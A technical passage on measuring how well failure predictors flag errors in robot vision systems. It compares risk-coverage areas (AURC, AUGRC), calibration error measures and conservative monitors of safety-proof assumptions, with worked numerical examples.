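A risk-coverage curve shows, at each threshold, the share of outputs a robot would still use and the share of those that would be failures. Unlike AUROC and the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall, it depends on how often the perception system fails. The curve comes from research on selective prediction, which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, and is common in medical imaging, where a doctor can take over the declined cases.

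A single point on the curve can give the undetected-failure probability that a safety argument needs. Researchers more often publish the area under the curve, which is much less useful for a robot that runs at one threshold.

### Coverage and two kinds of risk

Coverage is the share of outputs that the robot uses, and selective risk is the share of those outputs that are failures. Generalized risk, a term from Traub and colleagues, is the number of those same failures divided by the number of all outputs, including the discarded ones.

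The ten images from the AUROC example show how the two risks differ. The table starts with the image that has the lowest failure score and adds the others one at a time in order of increasing score, which is equivalent to gradually raising the threshold.

| Coverage | Image added | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | correct | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | correct | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | failure | 33% | 10% |
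| 40% | correct | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | correct | 20% | 10% |
| 60% | failure | 33% | 20% |
| 70% | failure | 43% | 30% |
| 80% | correct | 38% | 30% |
| 90% | failure | 44% | 40% |
| 100% | failure | 50% | 50% |

Selective risk jumps to 33% when the robot uses the third image, then falls as it uses more images with correct outputs. Generalized risk never falls, because using more images can't reduce the number of failures among those already used.

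Both risks follow exactly from the rates in earlier sections. With prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate F:

generalized risk = π(1 − r)

coverage = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − F)

selective risk = generalized risk / coverage

For the example run, these formulas give the same coverage (89.15%) and selective risk (0.056%) as before, and a generalized risk of 0.05%. At the threshold the robot uses, generalized risk is the undetected-failure probability.

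The conversion also works in reverse, so an engineer can recover an operating point from a paper that doesn't report recall. If the paper gives coverage c, selective risk s and the overall failure rate π, then recall is 1 − cs/π and the false-alarm rate is 1 − c(1 − s)/(1 − π).

Generalized risk is the relevant measure when a robot's operating time is fixed, because it gives the rate of undetected failures per hour. Selective risk gives the rate per unit of work done, so it is relevant when the amount of work is fixed. Suppose the example predictor's false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 50% while recall stays at 95%. The robot still uses 50 failed outputs in every 100,000 images, so generalized risk stays at 0.05%, but coverage drops to 49.55% and selective risk nearly doubles, to 0.10%. A robot that patrols for a fixed number of hours would have the same number of undetected failures as before.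 A delivery drone that needs 89,150 accepted outputs to reach its destination would have to fly for five hours instead of 2.8, and would use about 90 failed outputs on the way instead of 50.

### The error curve in robotics

Daftry and colleagues drew a similar curve for their forest drone, using the size of the depth error instead of a count of failures. They ranked the test images by predicted reliability, kept a share from the top, and plotted the mean depth error of the kept images against that share. They call this the risk-averse metric and credit it to Zhang and colleagues' work on ALERT.

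Their text is unclear about what the horizontal axis shows. They call it the failure rate and define it as the proportion of images on which the system gives no decision, but then write that they retain that proportion and discard the rest. They also expect a good predictor's error to be low at the left end of the axis and to rise toward the right, which fits only if the axis shows coverage, the share of images kept. A reader who relied on the name "failure rate" would read the curve backwards.

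Daftry and colleagues used the curve to compare their predictor with three depth systems' own uncertainty estimates. Their predictor did better, and the gap was largest for an inaccurate system based on non-linear regression, whose own estimates were hardly better than chance at identifying bad images. This comparison is useful for choosing between predictors.

Mean error is weaker evidence about safety because it doesn't limit how large individual errors can be. The mean is 0.2 metres if every kept depth map is off by 0.2 metres, but also if 1% of them are off by 20 metres and the rest are exact. A controller that tolerates errors of up to one metre could use every depth map in the first case, but would get one it can't tolerate in every hundred images in the second. Daftry and colleagues also don't report the share of images kept at 0.5, the threshold they used when flying their drone.

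### Three areas

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average selective risk over all coverages. For the ten images it is 0.286, the mean of the selective-risk column. A lower AURC is better. A predictor that scores images at random has an expected AURC equal to the overall failure rate.

Excess AURC is the AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ranking of the same outputs would have. A perfect ranking here would put the five correct outputs first and the five failures last, giving an AURC of 0.177, so the excess is 0.109. The subtraction was meant to remove the effect of the perception system's accuracy and leave only the quality of the ranking, but Traub and colleagues cite several studies showing that accuracy still affects the result.

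AUGRC, which Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the average of generalized risk over all coverages. Writing acc for the share of correct outputs, they prove that

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2

For the ten images, AUROC is 0.80 and acc is 0.5, so AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175. If two outputs are drawn at random, AUGRC is the probability that the first is a failure and the predictor rates it as more reliable than the second, whether or not the second is also a failure.

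Averaging the generalized-risk column in the table gives 0.20, while the formula gives 0.175 because it assumes straight lines between the points, starting from zero. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, notes that the choice of method can change which of two systems scores better. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, and for 100,000 images it would be negligible.

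Tied scores can cause larger errors. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found that a very confident image classifier often produced scores so close to 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 1. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this happened to 82% of the scores at ordinary 32-bit precision. AURC was 0.00095 at 64-bit precision, 0.0035 at 32-bit and 0.0076 at 16-bit. A robot whose onboard computer uses low precision to save time has the same problem while operating, since no threshold can separate images with equal scores.

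AURC and AUGRC can also be calculated from the size of each error instead of a yes-or-no failure. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four scans whose errors are 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Swapping the two best scans in the ranking changes a rank correlation by as much as swapping the two worst, though the first mistake is more serious because the errors differ by 0.4 rather than 0.02. AURC rises by 0.1 for the first swap and by less than 0.002 for the second. A robotics team could apply the same method to depth error in metres, but the result would still be an average, with no bound on the error.

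### Confident failures and AURC

A failure with high confidence counts in selective risk at almost every coverage, and it raises the risk most at low coverage, where the average is over very few images. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact weight of a failure in AURC as −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of all images with confidence no higher than the failure's. In AUGRC, the failure's weight is G.

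| Where the failure ranks | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% of images | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Above 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Above 90% | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| Above 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| Most trusted of 100,000 | 12.1 | 1.00 |

In a test set of 100,000 images, the most trusted failure affects AURC as much as 17 failures in the middle of the ranking do, but it affects AUGRC only as much as two do.

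As a result, AURC can improve when both the perception system and the predictor get worse. Traub and colleagues show this with rankings of 20 predictions, and other examples are easy to construct. Suppose two systems each process 20 images, ranked from most to least trusted. System A fails on three, ranked 1st, 19th and 20th, and system B fails on four, ranked 11th to 14th.

| | System A | System B |
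|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.108 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.054 | 0.080 |

System B is less accurate than system A and ranks its failures less well, but it has a better AURC because one of system A's failures is its most confident prediction.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal in real results on CIFAR-10. One method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, yet had the worse AURC. The classifier made 446 errors, and the four with the highest confidence produced the first four peaks in the selective-risk curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. For both methods, the highest-confidence errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may amplify labelling mistakes. Something similar could happen in robotics where the ground truth comes from another sensor. Daftry and colleagues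 treated stereo depth as the truth, so a correct depth map would count as a confident failure on any image where the stereo was wrong.

Traub and colleagues then ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both AURC and AUGRC. The top three differed between the two measures on five of the six datasets. The rankings held up when they resampled each test set 500 times, so chance variation in the test images is an unlikely explanation. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, the method with the reversed result moved from eighth place under AURC to third under AUGRC. These changes show that the choice of measure matters, but not that AUGRC is better for any particular use.

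AURC prefers system B, which is the better choice for a robot that needs extremely high recall. System B can avoid all of its failures by discarding half of the images, while system A would have to discard every image to avoid its top-ranked failure. At 90% coverage, however, system A uses one failed output and system B uses four. AURC responds to the blind spots that ruin a high-recall safety argument, but its logarithmic weights do not depend on how many failures the robot can tolerate.

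### Trading accuracy against detection

AUGRC has no such reversals, since it always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. When both change, the formula determines how much of a gain in one offsets a loss in the other, and this trade-off can give odd results.

Suppose system X has 99% accuracy and a predictor with an AUROC of 0.95. Its AUGRC is 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01²/2 = 0.000545. System Y has 99.9% accuracy and a predictor that scores images at random. Its AUGRC is lower, at 0.0005, so Y is better by this measure even though its predictor can't distinguish failures from correct outputs.

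When failures are rare, AUGRC is close to π(1 − AUROC), where π is the failure rate. System Y's failure rate is a tenth of system X's, but its 1 − AUROC is ten times as high, so the two systems have nearly the same AUGRC.

The next table shows each system's expected number of undetected failures in 100,000 images at single thresholds, assuming that system X's scores follow two equal bell curves.

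| False-alarm rate | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 500 | 99 |
| 10% | 148 | 90 |
| 25% | 49 | 75 |
| 50% | 10 | 50 |

System Y is five times safer than system X for a drone that can tolerate false alarms on 1% of its images, but system X is five times safer for a robot that can discard half of its images. The two are about equal at a false-alarm rate of 17 or 18%. Their AUGRC values, 54.5 and 50 undetected failures per 100,000 images, are averages over this whole range and beyond, so they don't show the difference that would determine which system to choose.

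If the failure rate π is known, AUGRC contains no more information than AUROC, because the formula can be solved for either one. AUGRC therefore ranks methods of equal accuracy in the same order as AUROC and can't serve as an independent check. It also gives no stronger guarantee about undetected failures. At a false-alarm rate F, the undetected-failure probability is at most π(1 − AUROC)/F. For system X at a 10% false-alarm rate, this upper bound is 0.5%, while the bell curves give 0.15%. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the failure rate.

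### Whether to include the perception system's accuracy

AUROC judges only the predictor, while AURC and AUGRC judge the predictor and the perception system together. Researchers disagree about which is right.

Jaeger and colleagues argue for judging a classifier's accuracy and the detection of its failures together, because many methods for predicting failure also change the classifier. For example, a method that adds a term to the training objective may cause new errors. If those errors are easy to detect, AUROC rises, and the method gets credit for finding failures it created. Reporting accuracy separately would reveal this, but anyone ranking the methods would still have to decide how to weigh accuracy against AUROC.

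Jaeger and colleagues' main example compares ConfidNet, Corbière and colleagues' separate network for estimating confidence, with a simple method that averages the classifier's output over 50 passes with random units switched off. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and it gave the lower AURC on both sets, with 0.0052 against 0.0053 on CIFAR-10 and 0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100. They conclude that averaging is the better method for preventing undetected errors.

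Bernhardt and colleagues object that a risk-coverage curve does not separate a classifier's accuracy from the quality of its confidence scores. An ensemble of several networks is usually more accurate than a single network, so its curve can be lower even if its confidence scores are no better at finding failures. A reader may wrongly credit the scores for the lower curve, so Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC and the false-positive rate at a fixed true-positive rate instead. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) raises the same objection to AURC but still reports the metric.

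When Jaeger and colleagues replaced a small convolutional network with a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, AURC fell from 0.0056 to 0.00095. The error rate dropped from 5.65% to 1.24%, while AUROC rose only from 0.937 to 0.949. As they acknowledge, nearly all of the improvement in AURC came from making fewer errors.

Accuracy doesn't always dominate AUGRC, though. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses AUGRC as one of its main scores for classifiers under adversarial attack, where errors are frequent. Two of the training methods that were most accurate under attack had comparatively poor AUGRC, because the attacks had also degraded the ranking of their confidence scores, which accuracy doesn't measure.

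Zenk and colleagues side with Jaeger and colleagues and use AURC as their main measure, but they largely address the objection to it. They advise comparing confidence scores on the same underlying model wherever possible, which keeps accuracy constant, and they mark the comparisons where this is impossible. The papers that support including accuracy are also not fully independent, since Jaeger, Traub, Zenk and their colleagues all worked at the German Cancer Research Center and their papers share several authors. Jaeger recommended AURC and later co-wrote the criticism of it.

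The two camps are answering different questions. An engineer who has already chosen a depth network needs to know which predictor finds more of its failures, so the network's accuracy is irrelevant. An engineer who is choosing a whole system should include accuracy, because the robot is exposed to every failure that the predictor misses. At a fixed threshold, the probability of an undetected failure is the failure rate times the missed-failure rate, so there is no dispute about how to combine the two. Averaging over thresholds is what makes an arbitrary weighting necessary.

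Reporting the two factors separately is still useful. Suppose fog makes systems X and Y both fail on 5% of images, and system X's predictor keeps its 95% recall at a 25% false-alarm rate. System X would use failed outputs on 0.25% of images and system Y on 3.75%. An AUGRC measured in clear weather doesn't reflect this difference, because system Y's score benefits from accuracy that it loses in fog.

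### One coverage out of many

AUGRC is the probability of an undetected failure, averaged with equal weight over all coverages from 0 to 100%. Half of the weight therefore falls on coverages below 50%, where the robot would ignore most of its vision outputs. If 1% of outputs are failures and false alarms must be very rare, coverage has to be about 99% or higher, a range that gets only 1% of the weight.

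*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports an experiment in which a policy had a favourable area because it did well at coverages of 50 to 70%, yet was the worse choice at 80%. This contradicts the paper's earlier claim, a common mistake, that a policy with a low area is consistently safe whatever coverage the user chooses.

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, propose leaving out the low coverages and starting the area at the coverage equal to the system's accuracy, which is the highest coverage a perfect predictor could reach without accepting a failure. On ImageNet, the ViT network had an excess AURC of 0.025, far better than ConvNext's 0.042. Over the restricted range the two were almost level, at 0.0065 and 0.0064 respectively.

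For a robot with a 1% failure rate, the restricted range runs from 99 to 100% coverage, which is about right if false alarms must be rare. But the example predictor reaches 95% recall at 89.15% coverage, which is outside this range. The range also changes with the accuracy of the perception system, so two depth networks with different accuracies would be evaluated over different ranges.

Ao and colleagues also report the accuracy at the start of this range as a "Trust Index". At that point the system discards exactly as many images as it has failures, so the number of missed failures equals the number of false alarms. One of their networks, Swin, has an overall accuracy of 84.4% and a Trust Index of 0.901. The conversion formulas give a recall of about 46% for these values, so the system misses more than half of Swin's failures.

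Reporting risk at fixed coverages avoids averaging. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives AURC together with selective risk at 50, 70, 80 and 90% coverage. These levels may suit a clinic, but at 90% coverage the example robot would discard 10% of its images. At most a tenth of those could be failures, so it would get at least 3,240 false alarms an hour. *Asymmetric Duos* instead reports the coverage a system can reach at a required accuracy. A robot's designers could similarly report the coverage it can reach at a required undetected-failure probability. Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are irrelevant to the use, and Jaeger and colleagues say that a single point may be more appropriate for some applications.

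Comparing areas also takes many labels. No labels are needed to show that two candidates with identical predictions are equally accurate, but their AUGRCs can still differ if they assign high confidence to different images. In Kuboyama's tests with pretrained image classifiers, identifying the candidate with the best AUGRC with certainty took between 68 and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting a candidate within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50 and 67%. That tolerance would be too loose for a robot that rarely fails, because systems X and Y each have an AUGRC of only about 0.0005.

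None of these measures reflects how much harm a failure does, unless the error itself is weighted. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same positions in the ranking have the same AURC and excess AURC, however much harm each error does. The proof extends to any measure that uses only the ranked sequence of right and wrong answers, such as AUGRC. A depth network that fails over open fields and one that fails between trees could therefore have identical curves.

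A risk-coverage curve can be used without a predictor to test whether a target accuracy is feasible at a given coverage. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, based on a known limit: if a system is right on a share p of cases and answers a share c, its accuracy on the answered cases can't exceed p/c, however good its confidence scores. In the paper's evaluation of eight small language models on diagnosing very rare diseases, the best model was right 4.6% of the time. If it answered one case in ten, it could be right on at most 46% of those cases, even with perfect confidence scores.

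For a robot, the same limit means the undetected-failure probability is at least π + c − 1. If the depth network fails on 1% of images and the drone's battery allows it to discard only 0.1%, at least 0.9% of all images will be undetected failures. No predictor can lower that minimum, so the designers would need a better depth network or a drone that can stop more often.

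## Calibration error of predicted failure probabilities

AUROC, the false-alarm rate at a fixed recall and the areas under risk-coverage curves depend only on the order of a predictor's scores. Many predictors, however, give scores meant as probabilities, such as a 3% chance that a depth map is a failure. Calibration error measures how far these probabilities are from the observed frequency of failures. Accurate probabilities help engineers choose a threshold, but a small calibration error is not evidence that a predictor catches failures.

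### Expected calibration error

A predictor is calibrated if, for every score s, a share s of the images with that score are failures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average departure from this ideal. With S for an image's score:

ECE = average over all images of |P(failure | S) − S|

Nobody knows P(failure | S) exactly, so researchers estimate calibration error by sorting test images into bins by score. For each bin, they measure the gap between the average score and the fraction of its images that are failures. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images. Here is an example with 1,000 images.

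| Score | Images | Average score | Failures | Share of failures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 700 | 5% | 14 | 2% | 3 points |
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 20 | 20% | 10 points |
| 40–60% | 80 | 50% | 48 | 60% | 10 points |
| 60–80% | 70 | 70% | 49 | 70% | 0 points |
| 80–100% | 50 | 90% | 30 | 60% | 30 points |

ECE is 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.08 × 10 + 0.07 × 0 + 0.05 × 30 = 5.4 percentage points, or 0.054. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.30. Both measures ignore the direction of the gap. The predictor underestimates the risk of failure when it predicts a probability between 40 and 60%, which is dangerous for a robot, and overestimates it when it predicts one above 80%, which at worst causes false alarms.

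The Brier score is the mean of (s − y)², where y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a correct output. If every image had its bin's average score, the Brier score here would be 0.083. Calibration gaps account for only 0.007 of this, and the rest comes from bins that mix failures with correct outputs. A predictor that gave every image a score of 16.1%, the overall failure rate, would have an ECE of zero but a worse Brier score, 0.135.

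The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) derives such rules from decisions, scoring a forecast by the loss that results from acting as though it were right.

### Calibrated predictors that detect nothing

The example run has 100,000 images and 1,000 failures. The next table shows four extreme predictors on it.

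| Scores | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every image | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| 0% for every image | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.5 |
| 60% for failures, 40% for correct outputs | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 100% for failures, 0% for correct outputs | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The predictor that always gives 1% is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish between images. Depending on the threshold, it raises an alarm on every image or on none. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that calibration controls the average failure probability over images with the same score, not the probability for each image.

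A predictor that always gives 0% never raises an alarm, but its ECE is only 0.01, which is the failure rate. If the robot failed a tenth as often, the same predictor's ECE would be 0.001. A predictor that gives 60% for every failure and 40% for every success has by far the worst ECE and Brier score in the table, but with a threshold of 50% it catches every failure with no false alarms.

Good calibration therefore doesn't imply good ranking, or vice versa. However, if a predictor is perfectly calibrated, a higher score always means a higher chance of failure, so its ROC curve is concave and its AUROC is at least 0.5.

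In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) trained networks to predict from camera images whether a vehicle would still be safe a given number of steps later. For predictions 180 steps ahead on a simulated racing car, recalibration cut one network's ECE from 0.139 to 0.009. But a network of the same kind that gave yes-or-no answers labelled 54% of the unsafe cases as safe. Recalibration makes the predicted probabilities more accurate, but it adds no information about which images are dangerous.

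Some of these results should be read with caution. Another network on the same task has a published ECE of 0.0007 and a Brier score of 0.26, but a predictor calibrated that well should have a Brier score of at most about 0.25, the score for always predicting 50%.

### A threshold from costs

Calibrated probabilities are useful when engineers can put a cost on each kind of error. Suppose a missed failure costs M, a false alarm costs F, and an output has probability p of being a failure. Using the output costs pM on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p)F. The alarm is cheaper when

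p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the classic source on setting a decision threshold from the relative harm of each error, and *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) works through the case of two actions. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a failure probability of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that engineers with a calibrated predictor know how to move the threshold when the consequences of errors or the failure rate change. For example, if a drone flies over a crowd and a missed failure becomes ten times as harmful, engineers can lower the threshold to about 0.01% without retraining the predictor.

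A predictor's scores need correcting when the failure rate in use differs from the rate in its training data. Mao and colleagues balanced their training data so that half of the cases were unsafe. A predictor calibrated on such data would greatly overestimate the risk for a robot that fails on 1% of images. The true odds of failure would be 1/99 of the odds it gives, so a score of 50% would mean a 1% chance of failure, and the 0.1% threshold would correspond to a score of about 9%. This correction assumes that failures and correct outputs each look the same in use as in training.

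In the example run, counting each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as 1,000, the totals are as follows.

| Predictor | Missed failures | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 0%, so never raises an alarm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Always gives 1%, so always raises an alarm | 0 | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Example predictor with 95% recall | 50 | 9,900 | 59,900 |

An ECE of 0.01 can therefore go with a cost ten times higher than necessary. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that if the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to one, acting on the scores as given costs at most ECE more per image than acting on the best possible remapping of them. For this run, an ECE of 0.01 allows an excess of about 1,000,000 units, and the predictor that always gives 0% has an excess of 901,000. For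 the bound to limit the excess to 10,000 units, ECE would have to be 0.0001.

Calibration also bounds the rate of undetected failures. If the robot uses only outputs with scores below 0.1%, and those scores are calibrated, then fewer than 0.1% of all outputs can be undetected failures. Engineers could estimate the number of undetected failures in a flight without labels by adding up the scores of the images that the robot used. Both the bound and the estimate require accurate probabilities at and below the threshold, where ECE is least informative.

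### Calibration near the threshold

Researchers often compute ECE with ten bins of equal width, the lowest of which covers scores from 0 to 10%. If the average score is 1%, at least 90% of the images fall into that bin, because the average would exceed 1% if more than a tenth of the images scored above 10%. All scores near the 0.1% threshold are also in that bin, where overestimates and underestimates can cancel out.

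| Score | Images | Failures predicted | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 48,000 | 24 | 120 |
| 0.45% | 48,000 | 216 | 120 |
| 19% | 4,000 | 760 | 760 |

The images in the top two rows share a bin with 240 predicted failures and 240 actual failures, so the measured ECE is zero. But with a threshold of 0.1%, the robot uses the outputs for the 48,000 images that scored 0.05%, and 120 of those outputs are failures, five times the 24 predicted.

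Using 25 bins of 4,000 images each reveals the problem, because the three scores no longer share bins and ECE rises to 0.0019. That still looks negligible beside published values. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, switching to equal-count bins changed the calibration gap by no more than 0.7 percentage points. A change of 0.7 points is minor for those classifiers but is seven times the robot's threshold.

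Mao and colleagues used equal-count bins and a conformal method to put an upper bound on the calibration error in each bin. The bounds averaged 0.04 for a simulated cart balancing a pole, 0.06 for a small physical car and 0.09 for the simulated racing car. Even the 0.04 bound is too loose to distinguish a 0.1% chance of failure from a 4% chance.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. It equals twice the decision loss averaged uniformly over thresholds from 0 to 100%, so thresholds below 0.2% get only 0.2% of the weight.

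It is better to measure the error near the threshold. As *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes, a score needs to be calibrated only at the threshold if all higher-risk images score above it and all lower-risk ones below. But to estimate a failure rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, engineers need about 96 failures, which takes about 96,000 independent images that all score close to 0.1%.

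Rossellini and colleagues propose a measure, Cutoff Calibration Error, that suits decisions made with a threshold. For any interval of scores, they take the difference between the observed and predicted number of failures, as a share of all images. The measure is the largest such difference over all intervals. In the table above it is (120 − 24) / 100,000, or 0.096%. Applied to the interval below the threshold, it limits what a safety argument needs:

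undetected-failure probability ≤ predicted undetected failures as a share of all images + Cutoff Calibration Error

Here the right-hand side is 0.024% + 0.096% = 0.12%, which is exactly the observed rate.

They also prove that no method can reliably estimate ECE for every predictor with continuous scores, whereas Cutoff Calibration Error can always be estimated from test data. But their guarantee is loose. With 100,000 independent images and 99% confidence, the margin of error is 0.073, and reducing it to 0.0005 would take about two billion images. The margin is wide because it holds for every interval and every possible distribution of scores. An engineer who has already fixed the threshold can count the undetected failures instead, which takes far fewer images and doesn't require the scores to be probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) extends the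 guarantee to arbitrary decision rules, but a robot that raises an alarm when the score exceeds a single threshold has little need for that generality.

### Combining monitors of a proof's assumptions

Some researchers have used calibrated probabilities to connect run-time monitors to a safety proof, which holds only under certain assumptions, such as where the robot starts and how noisy its sensors are. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, then combines the estimates into one confidence that the proof applies. Higher values are better, unlike with a failure score.

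Their conservative calibration error (CCE) counts only overconfidence. It is the largest value, over all confidence levels p, of

p − P(assumption holds | confidence = p)

If CCE is zero or negative, the monitor never overestimates the chance that the assumption holds. For a failure predictor, the equivalent is the largest amount by which the failure frequency exceeds the score. In the 1,000-image example this is 0.10, from the bin between 40 and 60%. The 30-point gap in the top bin doesn't count because the score there is higher than the failure frequency. *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023) uses an average instead of a maximum, weighting each overconfident bin by its size, which gives 0.008 in the example.

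CCE adds directly to the risk. If a robot relies on its proof only when the confidence is at least 99.9%, the proof's assumption can still be false in up to 0.1% + CCE of those moments.

When a proof needs two assumptions to hold together, the simplest way to combine the monitors is to multiply their confidences. If the product is x, each confidence must be at least x, because neither can exceed one. If both monitors are calibrated, each assumption holds with probability at least x, and if the assumptions are independent at that level of confidence, both hold with probability at least x². The product can therefore be overconfident by up to x − x², which peaks at 0.25 when x = 0.5. Even when both monitors are perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees only a CCE of 0.25 or less.

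The guarantee is much better at high confidence. If the product of the two monitors' confidences is 99.9%, the guaranteed probability is 99.8%. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the monitors are imperfectly calibrated. For a product x and maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂, the guaranteed probability is (x − e₁)(x − e₂). In one of Ruchkin and colleagues' case studies, the measured errors were 0.157 and 0.322, so even a product of 100% would guarantee only 57%.

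They also consider a weighted average of the two confidences, for which their upper limit on ECE is never below 0.5, and the square of the product, which is more cautious. Engineers can also use logistic regression or a Bayesian estimate if they have recordings of both monitors on the same runs.

A final theorem extends the result from the assumptions to safety. If the combined confidence has a CCE of at most e for the assumptions, it also has a CCE of at most e for safety, because the system is proven safe when the assumptions hold and may stay safe even when they don't. The limit on ECE for safety is larger because it must include cases where the system is safe but the proof doesn't apply.

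Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In one, an underpowered car had to climb a hill within 110 steps, and in the other, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. They recorded 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the vehicle. The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety.

| | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Car: AUROC | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: CCE | Vehicle: AUROC |
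|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.316 | 0.796 |
| Model monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.317 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.184 | 0.821 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.784 | 0.239 | −0.044 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.143 | 0.829 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped. Squaring the product changed its calibration but not its AUROC. Still, a CCE of 0.18 means that at some confidence level the system was safe 18 percentage points less often than predicted. The tests used ten equal-width bins, which grouped all predictions from 90 to 100% together, so they could not check whether 99.9% confidence was justified.

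Ruchkin and colleagues penalised overconfidence more heavily during recalibration to make the monitors more cautious. For the underwater vehicle, this lowered the product's CCE from 0.184 to −0.08 but raised its ECE from 0.107 to 0.31. For the car, CCE fell only from 0.180 to 0.176, because the model monitor became less conservative where its confidence was above 90%, the range in which a robot would rely on its proof. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such confidences as an early warning rather than to make the final decision about safety, which seems right given these numbers.

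The theorems require a proof whose assumptions are strong enough to ensure safety, two monitors with known limits on their calibration error, and independence between the assumptions given the combined confidence. The error limits are hard to establish. Ruchkin and colleagues recalibrate with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, but Rossellini and colleagues show that this method can leave scores miscalibrated even with unlimited data.

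Ruchkin and colleagues consider independence a cautious assumption unless violations share a cause. But when two assumptions must both hold, a shared cause is harmless in this calculation. If each holds 90% of the time, multiplying gives 81%, but both hold 90% of the time if their violations always coincide. With redundant sensors, where only one of two cameras has to work, a shared cause makes the independence estimate too high. If each camera works 90% of the time, independence gives 99%, but the true figure is 90% if glare always blinds both cameras together.

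Cleaveland and colleagues prove that their monitor never overestimates safety if its model of the system is conservative and its state estimates are calibrated. In 500 simulated runs of a pair of water tanks, 74 of which ended with a tank empty or overflowing, their best monitor had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.0025. Neither of their case studies used a camera, and vision makes the theory harder to apply. They acknowledge that they can't prove the model conservative when it includes learned perception, because engineers have to estimate perception errors from samples, which describe average behaviour. The theorems also don't show that the monitor's confidence drops early enough for a fallback to work.

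### Calibration when conditions change

A predictor calibrated on one set of images can be badly miscalibrated on another. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) credits Ovadia and colleagues with showing that calibration degrades under such changes even when a classifier keeps part of its accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* tested classifiers on new varieties of familiar categories. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of its four datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. ECE rose from a range of 0.02 to 0.22 to a range of 0.09 to 0.46.

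Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, measured the effect on a small physical car that steers by camera around an indoor track. A network predicted from each image whether the car would still be on course up to 50 frames later. They then darkened or blurred the images, added noise to the steering and throttle commands, or delayed the processing.

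| ECE | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Best earlier method | Mao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.365 | 0.305 | 0.266 | 0.165 |
| Blur | 0.221 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.098 |
| Noisy commands | 0.251 | 0.194 | 0.152 | 0.076 |
| Delay | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.181 | 0.127 |

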